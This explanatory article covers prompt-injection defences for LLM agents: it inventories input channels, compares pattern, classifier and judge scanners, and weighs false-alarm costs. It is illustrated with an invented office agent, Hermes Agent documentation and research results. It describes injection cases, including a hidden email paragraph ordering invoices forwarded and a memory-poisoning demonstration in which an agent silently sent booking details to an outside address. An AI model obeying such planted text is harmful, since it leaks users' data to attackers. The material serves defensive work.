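# Keeping safety checks consistent across the input channels of LLM agents

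## What an LLM agent reads and what a scanner does

A large language model (LLM) is a program that repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. An LLM agent is a program that gives such a model tools, such as a mail search or a calendar, and runs it in a loop until it produces a final answer. Much of the text an agent handles comes from people other than its user, some of whom may want to redirect the agent. Developers therefore put scanners on the channels through which text arrives. A scanner is code, or another model, that inspects text and reports anything harmful. Developers often write each channel's scanner separately, and two scanners can disagree about the same sentence.

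### One request through an office agent

Porter is an invented office agent. Marta, who works in accounts, asks it to find the caterer's latest invoice and put the due date in her calendar. Before the model runs, Porter's program assembles a context window, which is all the text the model reads when it produces its next output. The window starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Next are descriptions of the tools, a context file with the office manager's house rules, and a note from memory (text that Porter stored in an earlier session) that Marta likes reminders two days ahead. Marta's message comes last. Each route by which text reaches the model is a channel.

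The model's first output is a tool call, a short structured line that names the mail search and its terms. The program runs the search and appends three emails to the window. Given the longer window, the model produces a second call, which opens the attached invoice, and the program appends the invoice too. A third call writes the calendar entry, and the calendar returns a confirmation. On its fourth run, the model produces a sentence giving Marta the date. By then the window holds text from the developer, the office manager, Marta, the caterer and whoever sent the other two emails.

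Real agents follow much the same cycle. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break it into six steps: the agent receives its prompts, retrieves documents if it has a database of them, reasons about a plan if its developer wants that, generates a tool call, executes the call, and adds the result to its context before repeating the cycle. They count the system and user prompts as trusted, retrieved documents as partly trusted and tool results as untrusted. But all of these share one context window, with only textual separators between them. Anthropic lists system instructions, tools, external data and message history among the things a developer has to manage in that window, and points out that an agent in a loop keeps generating more material for it.

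### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Databases once had a similar problem. Programs send them commands in a language called SQL, and careless programs pasted a user's input straight into the command, so an attacker could type a database command into a web form. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that LLMs may never get an equivalent fix. A model has no separate slot for data and simply predicts the next token in a sequence.

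Developers label the parts of the context window to show where the user's message ends and a tool result begins, and they train models to give some labels priority over others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how far the labels govern what happens inside the model. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to tell the labels apart. Because the passages were the same, the probes could pick up only the effect of the label. The researchers then put real user messages under the label for tool results. If the label determined how the model represented the text, the probes should have classified these messages as tool text. Across four models, the probes instead gave the messages a 76–88% probability of coming from the user and at most 20% of coming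 from a tool.

The measure also tracked how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate was 2% where the planted command registered least strongly as user text and 70% where it registered most strongly. Ye and colleagues probed models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and leave larger ones to future work, so the exact figures may not carry over to the biggest current systems.

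Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a formal measure of this separation and found that every model they tested scored poorly. Prompt engineering and fine-tuning either barely helped or made the models less useful. Those models are old now, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still lists the separation as an open research problem and describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. Unlike a best-effort check, a security boundary is a control that the developer promises will hold against an attacker.

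### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that someone places in an agent's input so that the model treats it as an instruction from the operator (whoever runs the agent), who did not give it. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two forms. In direct injection, the user types the harmful text. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves it in a web page, document or tool result that the agent fetches during ordinary work.

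One of Porter's three emails might contain a hidden paragraph with instructions for the assistant to forward the firm's invoices to an outside address. Marta would not see the paragraph, and the sender would not need an account on Porter. David C describes a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that the recruiter's screening system approves it.

Some instructions inside documents are legitimate, though. Marta may ask Porter to work through the steps in an onboarding checklist, and a context file exists to give instructions. Wang and colleagues call tasks like the checklist context-dependent. By their count, 34 of the 41 published defences they reviewed cannot support such tasks, because those defences accept instructions only from the user's prompt. A scanner that flagged every imperative sentence would have the same fault. A scanner needs to flag only the instructions that nobody with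 authority gave, but the wording alone often does not show who gave them.

### Misses and false alarms

A scanner sits between a channel and the context window. It takes in text and returns a verdict, and the surrounding program then drops the text, adds a warning, asks a person or lets it through. A scanner can fail to flag harmful text (a miss) or flag harmless text (a false alarm).

It is easy to eliminate either false alarms or missed injections if the other error is ignored. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of long documents, includes a paper-reviewing task on which one detector raised no false alarms but missed every injection, while another caught every injection but also flagged every harmless input. Researchers therefore often fix the false-alarm rate, commonly at 1%, and report the share of injections a scanner catches at that rate.

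A scanner's false-alarm rate has to be low because attacks are rare. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, cites earlier work that makes this argument. Suppose Porter takes in 10,000 tool results a week, of which 10 carry an injection, and its scanner catches 80% of injections at a 1% false-alarm rate. The scanner will raise 8 true flags and about 100 false ones. Whoever reviews the flags will find one real attack in every thirteen or fourteen, and will probably start skimming.

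The more tool results a task has, the more likely it also is to trigger a false alarm. If a scanner flags a share *f* of harmless tool results, and the flags are independent, a task with *n* harmless results has no false alarms with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, by replaying the correct tool calls with no attacker present. This gave 339 harmless results from 97 tasks, about 3.5 per task. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the results. At that rate, the formula gives about 71% of tasks interrupted, close to the measured 69.1%.

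### Three kinds of scanner

The simplest scanner is a list of **text patterns**, usually regular expressions, a notation for describing sets of strings. It reads the bare characters, often after normalisation, which converts text to a standard form. It returns the name of the rule that matched and the place where it matched, so a developer can see exactly why it fired. It needs no model and takes almost no compute. It typically misses attacks that have been reworded. David C advises being wary of any defence that blocks known bad phrases, since an attacker can rephrase without limit. Because the scanner checks only the wording, it also raises false alarms on harmless text, such as a security newsletter that quotes a well-known attack phrase.

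A **trained classifier** is a small model that has learned from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. It returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the developer sets the threshold above which text is flagged. The fifteen classifiers that Liu tested range from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which is small for language models. They accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time, so a longer document has to be truncated or split. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports that two widely used classifiers, Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard, each need a single pass of the model over the text.

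Classifiers can catch rewordings that pattern lists miss, but they work best on text that looks like their training data. Liu found that, at a 1% false-alarm rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code answers with planted attacks, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo's tool results. PIGuard's training set contained 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. It also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions from another collection, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed InjecAgent's attacks inside the tool results of a simulated shop, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the results with attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those with attacks it had not, so training on the wording alone gave it no advantage. Horizon-Labs, the detector that did best on both sets of tool results, caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo's and 100.0% of those in the shop's.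 Its training data included structured tool results with planted instructions, and Liu searched those data and found none of the benchmarks' attacks.

Classifiers' false alarms can look odd to a person. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a tool's message that a password had been updated. Some classifiers react to individual words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a classifier called Granite flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts that contained one word associated with attacks, and 10.62% of those with three. A classifier that raises few false alarms on one channel may also raise many on another. Prompt Guard 2 flagged fewer than 1% of harmless tool results in Liu's tests, but in *LongPIBench* it flagged 75% of harmless inputs in the paper-reviewing task and 95% in an email-summary task. Length may be part of the reason, because Liu split long inputs into segments and kept the highest score, and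 a longer document has more segments that could score high.

The third kind is a second language model that acts as **judge**. It receives a question written by the developer, the suspect text and sometimes the user's request. Liu asked two general-purpose models of 7 and 8 billion parameters whether a tool result tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for, and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the score. A judge can also return an explanation or a choice among several outcomes. *Security*, the documentation for Nous Research's Hermes Agent, describes a second model that assesses shell commands rather than incoming text. Low-risk commands go ahead, dangerous ones fail, and doubtful ones go to a person.

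A judge needs the most compute of the three, since every text requires a run of a model perhaps a hundred times the size of the smallest classifiers. Liu's judges caught between 54% and 78% of injections in tool results at a 1% false-alarm rate, which is respectable but below the best classifiers. Judges' errors depend heavily on how the question is worded. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared four wordings for the same judge on 10,054 prompts. The share of indirect injections caught ranged from 11%, with false alarms at 1.4%, to 93%, with false alarms at 18.9%. The wording that caught the most also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. Judges also have a built-in weakness because they are language models with the attacker's text in their context window, so everything said above about instructions and data applies to them too.

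### What consistency means

Suppose Porter has one scanner for incoming mail and another for notes it saves to memory. The mail scanner flags the hidden paragraph about forwarding invoices. A month later, the same paragraph arrives in meeting minutes, Porter saves it as a note, and the memory scanner doesn't flag it. Porter then loads the paragraph into later sessions, even though its developers already had a scanner that could detect it.

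Checks are consistent when the same harmful text gets the same verdict on every channel, unless a declared difference covers the case. A declared difference is a difference between two channels' checks that someone has written down with the reason for it. If *V*<sub>c</sub>(*t*) is the verdict on text *t* when it arrives by channel *c*, consistency means that *V*<sub>c</sub>(*t*) = *V*<sub>d</sub>(*t*) for every harmful *t* and every pair of channels *c* and *d*, except where a declared difference applies.

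The verdicts have to agree at the end of each channel's whole path, with labels and formatting in place. The rules can differ, so Porter could use patterns on context files and a classifier on mail and still meet the definition. Using identical scanners would not guarantee agreement, because channels wrap text differently and the wrapping can change the score. Sheltron, one of the classifiers in Liu's study, accepts a label for the source of the text. It flagged 85.6% of the harmless results from a set of simulated customer-service tasks when the label was "other", and 4.4% when it was "tool result". The label also affected how much harmful text it caught. On AgentDojo, with false alarms held at 1%, Sheltron caught 30.3% of injections with the label "other" and 20.1% with "tool result".

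Consistency is useful only among scanners that catch something, since scanners that flag nothing are also perfectly consistent. The definition does not cover harmless text, so false alarms may differ between channels without violating it, even when they are a nuisance.

Some differences in how channels are checked are deliberate. An instruction to copy the office manager on every invoice is normal in Porter's context file but suspicious in a stranger's email. Porter's developers can allow it in the file and flag it in the email, provided they document that context files may contain standing instructions about mail and emails may not.

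## Listing every path by which text reaches the model

Developers cannot compare the checks on two channels until they know both channels exist. If Porter's developers listed its channels from memory, they would probably name typed messages, emails and the house rules, since people see those. Building the inventory from the code takes longer, but it finds text that nobody thinks of as input. For each channel, the inventory records who can write to it, when the program loads it, how long the text persists and where a check can run.

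### Tracing text back from the model

A program runs a model by sending it a request, which contains the context window and the tool descriptions. The developer starts by finding every place in the code that sends a request. Porter's main loop is the obvious place, but Porter also calls a model to summarise long conversations and to choose what to save as notes.

The developer then logs a complete request from an ordinary session and divides it into pieces so that every character belongs to one. For each piece, the developer finds the line of code that added it and traces the value back to a template, a file, a database row or a reply from a server. The developer keeps tracing until they reach a person or organisation that can choose the words, because someone wrote the contents of each file or database. Once the list looks complete, the developer logs a scheduled run, a very long conversation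 and a session that uses every tool, and looks for text that no entry covers.

Reading the code that builds the system prompt does not reveal every path by which text reaches the model. Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly* explains that Hermes Agent builds a system prompt and normally reuses it for the whole session. This prompt holds the agent's identity, context files, a list of skills, memory and details such as the time. But Hermes adds other text only when it calls the model. For example, it puts passages from outside memory services and context from plugins into the user's message.

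Nous Research also keeps a copy of the stock system prompt and tool descriptions in its code repository. An automated test fails when the copy is out of date, so reviewers see the text whenever a code change alters it. Such a copy is a good start for an inventory, but it contains only default settings and bundled skills. The developer still has to examine a deployed agent's requests to see the context files and skills that users have added.

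Documentation helps developers find channels, but they have to check the details in the code. According to *Prompt Assembly*, Hermes looks for AGENTS.md only in the working directory at startup. Nous Research's *Context Files* instead describes a chain of these files, from the top of the code repository down to the working directory. If the second description is right, someone who can edit only a parent folder within the repository can still write to this channel.

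Text that a model wrote is harder to trace. If Porter saves a note after reading an email, the sender may have influenced the note. A cautious rule is to count everyone whose text was in the context window at the time. Let *W*(*c*) be the set of people who can write to channel *c*, and *D*(*s*) the set of people who can edit a store *s* directly. If the model writes to *s* while channels *c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c*<sub>k</sub> are in its window, then

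*W*(*s*) = *D*(*s*) ∪ *W*(*c*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ *W*(*c*<sub>k</sub>).

Porter's old notes are in the window when it writes new ones, so the sets of writers can depend on each other, and the developer repeats the calculation until no set grows. Only Porter's administrators can edit its memory directly, but *W*(memory) includes anyone who can send Marta an email. The rule overstates the exposure, since most emails leave no trace in the notes, but it omits a writer only if the developer has missed a channel.

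### Prompts, tools and other agents

**Typed prompts** come from anyone who can reach the agent. On messaging platforms, Hermes refuses everyone by default until the operator lists a user or approves a one-time code. It ignores email from strangers without replying because, as Nous Research points out, inboxes can contain unrelated mail. Authorised users also paste in text that other people wrote. A check can run when a typed prompt arrives. The prompt then stays in the context window until the session ends or the program condenses the conversation.

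**Scheduled prompts** are stored text that the program sends to the model at a set time. According to Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, a user can write the prompt or ask Hermes to create the job, in which case the model writes the prompt. A packaged profile from a third party can also include jobs. A recurring job stays in a file until someone removes it, and each run can also load skills and a project's context files. The program can run safety checks both when it saves a job and when it runs one.

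Some stored prompts have gaps that the program fills in when an outside event occurs. Nous Research's *Automation Blueprints* includes a template for reviewing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code repository. The program inserts each request's title and its author's user name, so the operator's prompt ends up containing a title written by whoever opened the request. Hermes can also run a script first and give its output to the model along with the prompt. In one of Nous Research's examples, a script collects cryptocurrency prices and the model analyses them. The developer has to trace where the script gets its data, because the prompt alone won't show it.

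**Tool descriptions** state what each tool does and what inputs it takes, and the program sends them to the model with every request. The agent's developers write the descriptions for built-in tools. For a tool on an outside server, the server's operator writes the description and may change it later. A check can run when the program first connects to the server and again whenever the description changes.

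**Tool results** contain text from whoever wrote the email, web page or file that the tool opened. They can also contain file names and error messages, which people forget to trace. The program adds each result to the model's input right after the tool call, and a check can run just before that step.

**Retrieved documents** reach the model through an index. The program splits documents into passages, stores them in the index, and adds the ones that match a query to the model's input. Anyone who can edit a source document can write to this channel, and a passage may stay in the index after someone deletes the original. A check at indexing covers the whole document, while a check at retrieval covers the passage as the model will receive it.

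**Summaries of earlier conversation** appear when a session becomes too long for the context window. The program has a model write a summary of the older part, then replaces that part with the summary. Everyone whose text was in the conversation counts as a writer of the summary. The summary may lose the labels that separated an email from Marta's request, so it could include a sentence from the email with nothing to show its source. A check can run on the conversation before it is summarized or on the summary afterwards.

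**Messages from other agents** can carry a user's text to agents the user can't contact directly. Unit 42, the threat-research group at Palo Alto Networks, built an investment assistant with three agents in each of two frameworks. Customers had direct access only to the first agent, which passed work to a news agent and a stock agent. In both versions, customers could ask the first agent to forward their text to either of the others. An inventory for that assistant would list customers as a source of text for all three agents, and each agent would need a safety check on the messages it receives.

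### How Hermes Agent loads context files

Anyone who can write to a project's folder can usually write its context files. In a shared code repository, that includes everyone whose changes the maintainers accept. The files persist until someone edits them, and the agent loads them as standing instructions. Nous Research's documentation of the loading sequence for Hermes shows when the safety check runs.

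At startup, Hermes goes through these steps:

1. It looks for context files in order of priority and loads only the first type it finds. Its own format, .hermes.md, has priority over AGENTS.md, which has priority over formats from other coding tools.
2. It reads each file as text.
3. It scans the text for patterns associated with prompt injection, such as phrases that tell the model to ignore earlier instructions, hidden HTML, commands that would send out credentials, and invisible characters. If a pattern matches, Hermes leaves out the whole file and puts a notice in its place.
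4. It shortens a file that is over the size limit, keeping 70% of the limit from the start and 20% from the end, with a marker between them. By default the limit grows with the model's context window, from 20,000 to 500,000 characters.
5. It combines the files under a heading that tells the model to follow them.
6. It adds the result to the system prompt.

Hermes also finds context files during a session. After each tool call, it checks the directories of any file paths in the call's arguments, along with up to five levels of parent directories, and skips those it has already visited. It runs the same scan on any context file it finds, shortens the file to 32,000 characters and appends it to the tool result. A developer who looks only at the startup code would therefore miss these files, and one who looks only at tool results might assume that all of the text came from the tool.

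The scan runs before the file is shortened, so it covers the middle of a long file, which the model may not see. The marker suggests that the model use its file tools to read the rest. If the model does, the missing text arrives as a tool result. The same file then has two entries in the inventory, and the developer can't assume that a check on one also covers the other.

Hermes treats SOUL.md, the file that sets the agent's personality, differently. It scans the file, but if a pattern matches, it normally shows a warning and loads the file anyway. Nous Research explains that the user wrote the file, that the file tools can't change it without the user's approval, and that security guidance may have good reason to quote an attack phrase. If the file came with a third party's profile, Hermes blocks it when a pattern matches. Hermes therefore has to check who wrote the file as well as what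 it contains.

### How a web page can end up in memory

Agents often write their own memory. In Hermes, the model saves short notes by calling a memory tool, and a background review after a turn may save more without the user asking. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* describes two memory files with limits of 2,200 and 1,375 characters. Hermes loads both into the system prompt only when a session starts, so a note saved during one session doesn't appear there until the next.

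The delay can hide where a problem began. In October 2025, Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* described an experiment with a travel assistant built on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for running LLM agents. The assistant could book, look up and cancel trips, and read web pages. The researchers gave each user a separate memory, kept Amazon's default templates for the main prompt and for summaries, and left the service's optional guardrails off.

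A test user asked the assistant to read a web page that contained hidden instructions. The assistant answered normally. When the session ended, the service used a model to summarise the conversation, including the page's text, for future use. The summary included the hidden instructions. Several days later, the user returned to book another trip, and the service loaded the summary as part of the system instructions. The assistant made the booking and sent the details to an outside address without telling the user.

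The instructions arrived as a tool result, entered memory as part of a summary and came back as system instructions, which gave them more influence over the model than the web page had. By then, the program no longer had to visit the page. Developers can set the service to keep memory for up to 365 days, so the effects of one visit could last for months.

Unit 42 does not consider this a vulnerability in Bedrock. Amazon told the researchers that its guardrails protect effectively when the policy for prompt attacks is switched on. The experiment was a single demonstration on an agent deliberately given little protection, so it shows that the path exists but not how often such an attack would work. According to the researchers, filtering any one of the address, the web page or the summariser's input could have stopped the attack.

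### Checks at writing, installation and loading

A **writing-time check** examines text before the program stores it. Hermes uses one for memory and refuses notes that match patterns for injection, stolen credentials or invisible characters. The program still has the surrounding conversation at that point, so it can record that a note followed an email from a stranger, or ask Marta to approve it. That information may be gone later unless the program saved the source with the note. *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a free tool that tracks the source of memory entries and can restore memory from an earlier snapshot.

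Write-time checks can look for credentials as well as injection. NVIDIA's *What prevents an AI coding agent from writing API keys it sees* (2026) describes a plugin that looks for 14 patterns of passwords and keys before an agent writes to its memory, skills or workspace files.

But a writing-time check works only on text that goes through it. If an administrator imports Porter's notes from an older system or restores them from a backup, the memory tool never runs, so the notes aren't checked. The agent may also have more than one way to write a file. Nous Research states that Hermes's write guards cover its two file-editing tools, but that its terminal can still change the same files. So the developer has to trace every route into the store, not only the memory tool.

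A **loading-time check** examines stored text just before the model reads it. It covers imported notes, hand edits and old backups, because it doesn't depend on how the text got there. It also uses the scanner's current rules, which may be better than those it had when Porter saved the note. It can scan all the notes together, in the format the model will receive. However, it may have no record of where a note came from, and it repeats the same false alarm every session until someone deals with it. Harmful text can also sit in the store for months before the check runs.

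For memory, the two checks complement each other. Suppose Porter reads meeting minutes and tries to save the paragraph about forwarding invoices. A check at writing time can stop the note and trace it to the minutes. If the paragraph instead came in with a batch of imported notes, only a check at loading time will find it.

Skills also need an **installation-time check**, because they arrive as packages that may contain instructions, reference documents and scripts. Before installation, the program can inspect all of these together, including files that the model might not open for weeks. A person is usually present to review the findings and decide whether to continue. In Nous Research's *Skills System*, Hermes quarantines a third-party skill while it scans the complete package. It then records the source, the scanner version, the findings and a hash, which is a short code calculated from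 the package's exact contents. If anyone changes the contents, the hash will almost certainly change too.

An installation-time check can't examine later changes. Skills in a project's code repository may change every time the user downloads the latest version, even if the user trusted the project only once. Hermes therefore scans these skills before adding them to the list that the model sees. It saves the result under the hash of their contents and scans again if the contents change, so a loading-time check takes little compute when nothing has changed. A new scanner rule can also make an old result out of date, which is part of the problem of keeping the rules aligned.

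The Hermes agent can also write a new skill from a web page or a folder of documents, and it can edit skills that the user installed earlier. None of that text was in the original package, so it also needs a check when the agent writes it. A skill's instructions may also include fetching a web page when the agent uses the skill. The page then arrives as a tool result, which no check on the package can cover.

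A program may load a skill in stages. Hermes first gives the model only each skill's name and description, then adds the full instructions when a task needs them, and reference files later still. A check on the full instructions would come too late for the description, so the program has to either check at every stage or check the whole package before the first one.

A later check can make up for a missing earlier one, as it does for third-party SOUL.md files. When a user installs someone else's profile, Hermes copies the file without scanning it. Hermes scans the file when loading it, and blocks it if a pattern matches. Nous Research documents both steps, so a reviewer can see that the protection depends entirely on the load-time scan.

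### Porter's completed inventory

Porter's developers first listed eleven channels, including messages from the firm's travel-booking agent. They then logged a week of requests and found two pieces of text that came from none of the listed channels.

The first was an email subject line inside a stored prompt. When an email reaches the firm's invoices address, Porter runs a prompt the office manager wrote, with the email's subject inserted. The developers had listed the prompt as the office manager's text, but anyone who can email the firm can choose the subject. The mail scanner checked only the results of the mail search tool, so it never received these subject lines.

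The second came from a tool that searches earlier conversations. The developers had treated its results as the firm's own data because the tool reads from the firm's database. It returns old messages word for word, as Nous Research describes for a similar search in Hermes. An email that Porter opened in March can therefore reach the model again in June, even if the memory scanner blocked Porter from saving a note about it.

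The last two rows of the finished table contain both paths. The table lists the places where developers could add a check, but they still have to decide what each check should detect.

| Channel | Who can write to it | When it loads | How long it persists | Where a check can stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Porter's developers | At the start of a session | Until the next release | Code review before release |
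| Tool descriptions | Porter's developers; the calendar supplier for its own tools | With every request | Until the developers or the supplier change them | At connection and after any change |
| Typed prompts | Staff, and the authors of anything they paste | When a message arrives | In the window until the session ends; in the archive for a year | On arrival |
| Scheduled prompts | Staff; Porter, when staff ask it to create a job | At the set time | Until someone deletes the job | When Porter saves the job and when it runs |
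| Context file | The office manager and anyone else with edit access to the folder | At the start of a session | Until someone edits the file | At loading |
| Memory | Administrators; through Porter, anyone whose text it reads | At the start of a session | Until Porter or an administrator removes the note | At writing and at loading |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can edit the staff handbook | When a passage matches a search | Until the program rebuilds the index | At indexing and at retrieval |
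| Tool results | Email senders, authors of web pages, people who send calendar invitations | After a tool call | In the window until the session ends or a summary replaces them; in the archive for a year | Before the program adds the result |
| Skills | The publisher; through Porter, anyone whose text it reads before editing a skill | Name and description at the start of a session; instructions when a task needs them | Until someone removes the skill | At installation, at writing and at loading |
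| Summaries of earlier conversation | Through the model, everyone whose text is in the conversation | When the conversation outgrows the window | Until the session ends | Before and after the model writes the summary |
| Messages from other agents | The operator of the travel-booking agent and anyone whose text that agent reads | When the other agent replies | In the window until the session ends; in the archive for a year | When Porter receives the message |
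| Email subject inside a stored prompt | Anyone who can email the invoices address | When the email arrives | In the window until that run ends; in the archive for a year | Before the program fills in the prompt |
| Search of earlier conversations | Everyone whose text appeared in an archived session | When Porter runs the search | In the archive for a year | Before the program adds the old messages |

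## Choosing the rules and the response for each channel

Porter's inventory lists thirteen channels, and some rules would cause trouble if they ran on all of them. A rule that looks for passwords is useful when Porter saves a note, but on incoming mail it would flag every message that gives a new employee a temporary login. For each rule and channel, Porter's developers have to decide whether the rule should run and what the program should do when it matches.

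### Which rules can run everywhere

A rule can run on every channel if honest people rarely write the text it looks for on any of them. Text that tells a model to disregard its earlier instructions comes close to meeting this condition, since almost nobody writes it except attackers and people discussing attacks. Other wording, such as an instruction to copy the office manager on every invoice, is normal on one channel and suspicious on another. A rule that looks for such wording should run only on the channels where it is suspicious.

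Some rules need exceptions before they can be used on any channel. Invisible characters can hide text from people while programs still read it, but some emoji contain them too. Nous Research has Hermes flag invisible characters in shell commands, because the command a person approves could differ from the one that runs, but exempt the characters that join the parts of an emoji.

Several of Hermes's scanners share a library of text patterns, which contained 36 patterns as of July 2026. Hermes sorts these patterns into three nested scopes, so a scanner at the strict scope also runs the patterns of the other two.

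| Scope | Intended for | What it adds | Patterns that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Any text | Attempts to override instructions, hidden HTML, commands that read or send out credentials | 11 |
| Context | Context files, memory and tool results | Attempts to change the agent's identity, orders to report to an attacker's server, names of hacking tools | 28 |
| Strict | Memory writes and skill installation | Changes to login keys or to the agent's own settings, requests to send text to a web address, passwords written out in full | 36 |

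Hermes's developers explain the split by who wrote the text and who can deal with an alarm. They want broad detection in tool results, which include web pages and bug reports that the user did not write. But they reserve the patterns most prone to false alarms for memory writes and skill installation, where a user can step in to resolve one. Login keys, for example, may well come up in a web page about setting up a server but almost never in a note about Marta's preferences.

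*Memory Tool Module*, the code that manages Hermes's notes, uses the strict scope both when it saves a note and when it loads one. It gives two reasons: the user can reword a note that the scanner flags by mistake, and a harmful note stays in the system prompt for the whole session and returns in every later one until someone removes it. Rubino's developers made the same choice for their agent program. They deliberately accept more false alarms on memory writes because the agent can rephrase a harmless note, but a planted instruction in memory has, in their words, "no antidote".

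The wording of a rule also affects how widely it can run. Context files are full of phrases such as "you must", so Hermes's developers write patterns that match vocabulary specific to attacks rather than commanding language in general. Even so, their list of hacking tools once included "praxis", an ordinary word that some people also choose as a name for their agent, so Hermes would have blocked any context file that contained it. The developers removed the word and added a test to stop anyone from putting it back.

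### How many alarms each channel can take

Suppose the whole company starts using Porter, and it takes in 10,000 tool results a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its scanner catches 90% of harmful results and flags 0.5% of harmless ones. On an average day it flags 0.9 harmful results and 0.005 × 9,999 ≈ 50 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged results are harmful.

In general, if a share *p* of items is harmful, and the scanner flags a share *r* of the harmful items and *f* of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are right is

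*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A scanner that caught every attack would barely improve matters, because only 1 in 51 alarms would be right, still under 2%. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more. For half the alarms to be right, Porter's scanner could flag only about 0.009% of harmless results, or 1 in 11,000.

Memory has much less traffic. If Porter saves 20 notes a day and the memory scanner flags 5% of harmless ones, it raises one false alarm a day. That is ten times the false-alarm rate for tool results, but a fiftieth as many false alarms. Porter can ask the person whose conversation led to the note, who can usually answer in a few seconds.

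The memory scanner's alarms are no more accurate, though. Suppose 1 note in 2,000 is harmful, which works out to one every hundred days. In that time the scanner flags about 100 harmless notes and an average of 0.9 harmful ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are right. The higher false-alarm rate is acceptable only because an alarm takes little effort to handle, while a missed note can do serious harm.

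Developers can make this comparison explicit. Let *M* be the cost that the program avoids when it catches a harmful item, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. The rule is worth running if *prM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*fF*, or equivalently if

*M* / *F* > (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pr*).

With the figures above, the right-hand side is about 56 for tool results and 111 for memory. If a false alarm on a tool result stops a task and takes ten minutes of someone's time, each catch has to save more than nine hours of work and damage. If a false alarm on memory means someone spends ten seconds answering a question about a note, each catch has to save about 19 minutes. Cleaning up after a planted note would almost certainly take longer than that.

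These estimates are crude, and *p* is usually a guess. But the calculation shows that a rule can be worth running with one response and not with another, because the response determines *F*. The response also affects *M*, since a warning can't prevent anything if nobody reads it.

### Blocking, removing, warning and asking

If the program **blocks** an item, none of it reaches the model. This is the safest response when the alarm is correct, but a false alarm often does more harm under blocking than under any other response, because one flagged sentence in Porter's context file would keep all the house rules from the model. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation for people who build on its browser, recommends blocking tool results in which a classifier detects an injection and having the agent's program return an error instead.

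The error message should depend on the rule's purpose. When NVIDIA's plugin stops an agent from saving a password or key, the error lists the patterns the plugin found, so the agent can save the note without the secret, as the developer wants. If a rule is meant to stop an action, the error should not lead the agent to reword its attempt. Hermes users can list commands that must never run, and the error for a blocked command includes an instruction not to retry or rephrase it.

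The program can instead **remove** the flagged part and keep the rest. When Hermes loads memory, *Memory Tool Module* replaces a flagged note with a placeholder in the system prompt and leaves the other notes alone. The original stays in the file so that the user can see and delete it, since silently dropping the note would hide the attack.

A program can also remove injected instructions without detecting them. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) proposes parsing each tool result so that the model receives only the precise data it needs. If Porter needs an invoice's due date, the program could extract the date and check that it is valid, and a paragraph of instructions would fail that check. This wouldn't help Marta if she asked for a summary of an email, because the model would need the sentences themselves. Microsoft warns in its guidance for agent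 developers that cleaning up text loses information and that developers have to keep re-tuning the method.

A **warning** lets the text through and reports the match. A false alarm then does little harm, but the protection depends heavily on someone reading the warning, so it suits only channels whose authors the developer already trusts. When a pattern matches in the user's own SOUL.md, Hermes logs the pattern's name and marks the file in the list of loaded context. Nous Research advises users who did not write the flagged text to treat the warning as a sign that something else edited the file.

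**Asking a person** adds knowledge that the scanner lacks, such as whether Marta wanted Porter to remember something. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends sending suspicious memory inputs to human review, including those from tools, other agents or merged old notes. The question has to include the text of the note and the email it came from, because Marta can't judge from "Rule 14 matched. Save anyway?" alone.

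People who are asked to approve many harmless commands in a row tend to stop reading the questions. Nous Research offers a command that looks through a user's past approvals and suggests which shell commands to approve permanently. This would mean fewer questions, but it could also turn careless answers into standing permission. So the command never suggests the most destructive kinds of shell command, however often the user has approved them, and it changes nothing until the user picks from its suggestions.

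A user's confirmation shouldn't replace a security scan. When someone clicks a link to install a skill in Nous Research's Hermes desktop program, they must first confirm the install, and the program then runs its usual security scan. The scan is still needed because the user can confirm that they wanted the skill but probably hasn't read its scripts.

### Marking text as untrusted data

Blocking, removing, warning and asking usually happen only after a scanner flags something. A program can also mark everything on a channel as untrusted data. The system prompt then explains the mark and instructs the model to use the marked text as information without following instructions in it. Because marking doesn't depend on a scanner's verdict, it raises no false alarms and doesn't interrupt anyone.

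Chrome for Developers compares two ways to do this. With delimiting, the program puts tags or unusual characters around the text. This takes few tokens, and developers can still read the text when debugging. It can fail if the model mistakes something inside the text for the closing tag, so Chrome for Developers recommends it only when the risk is low.

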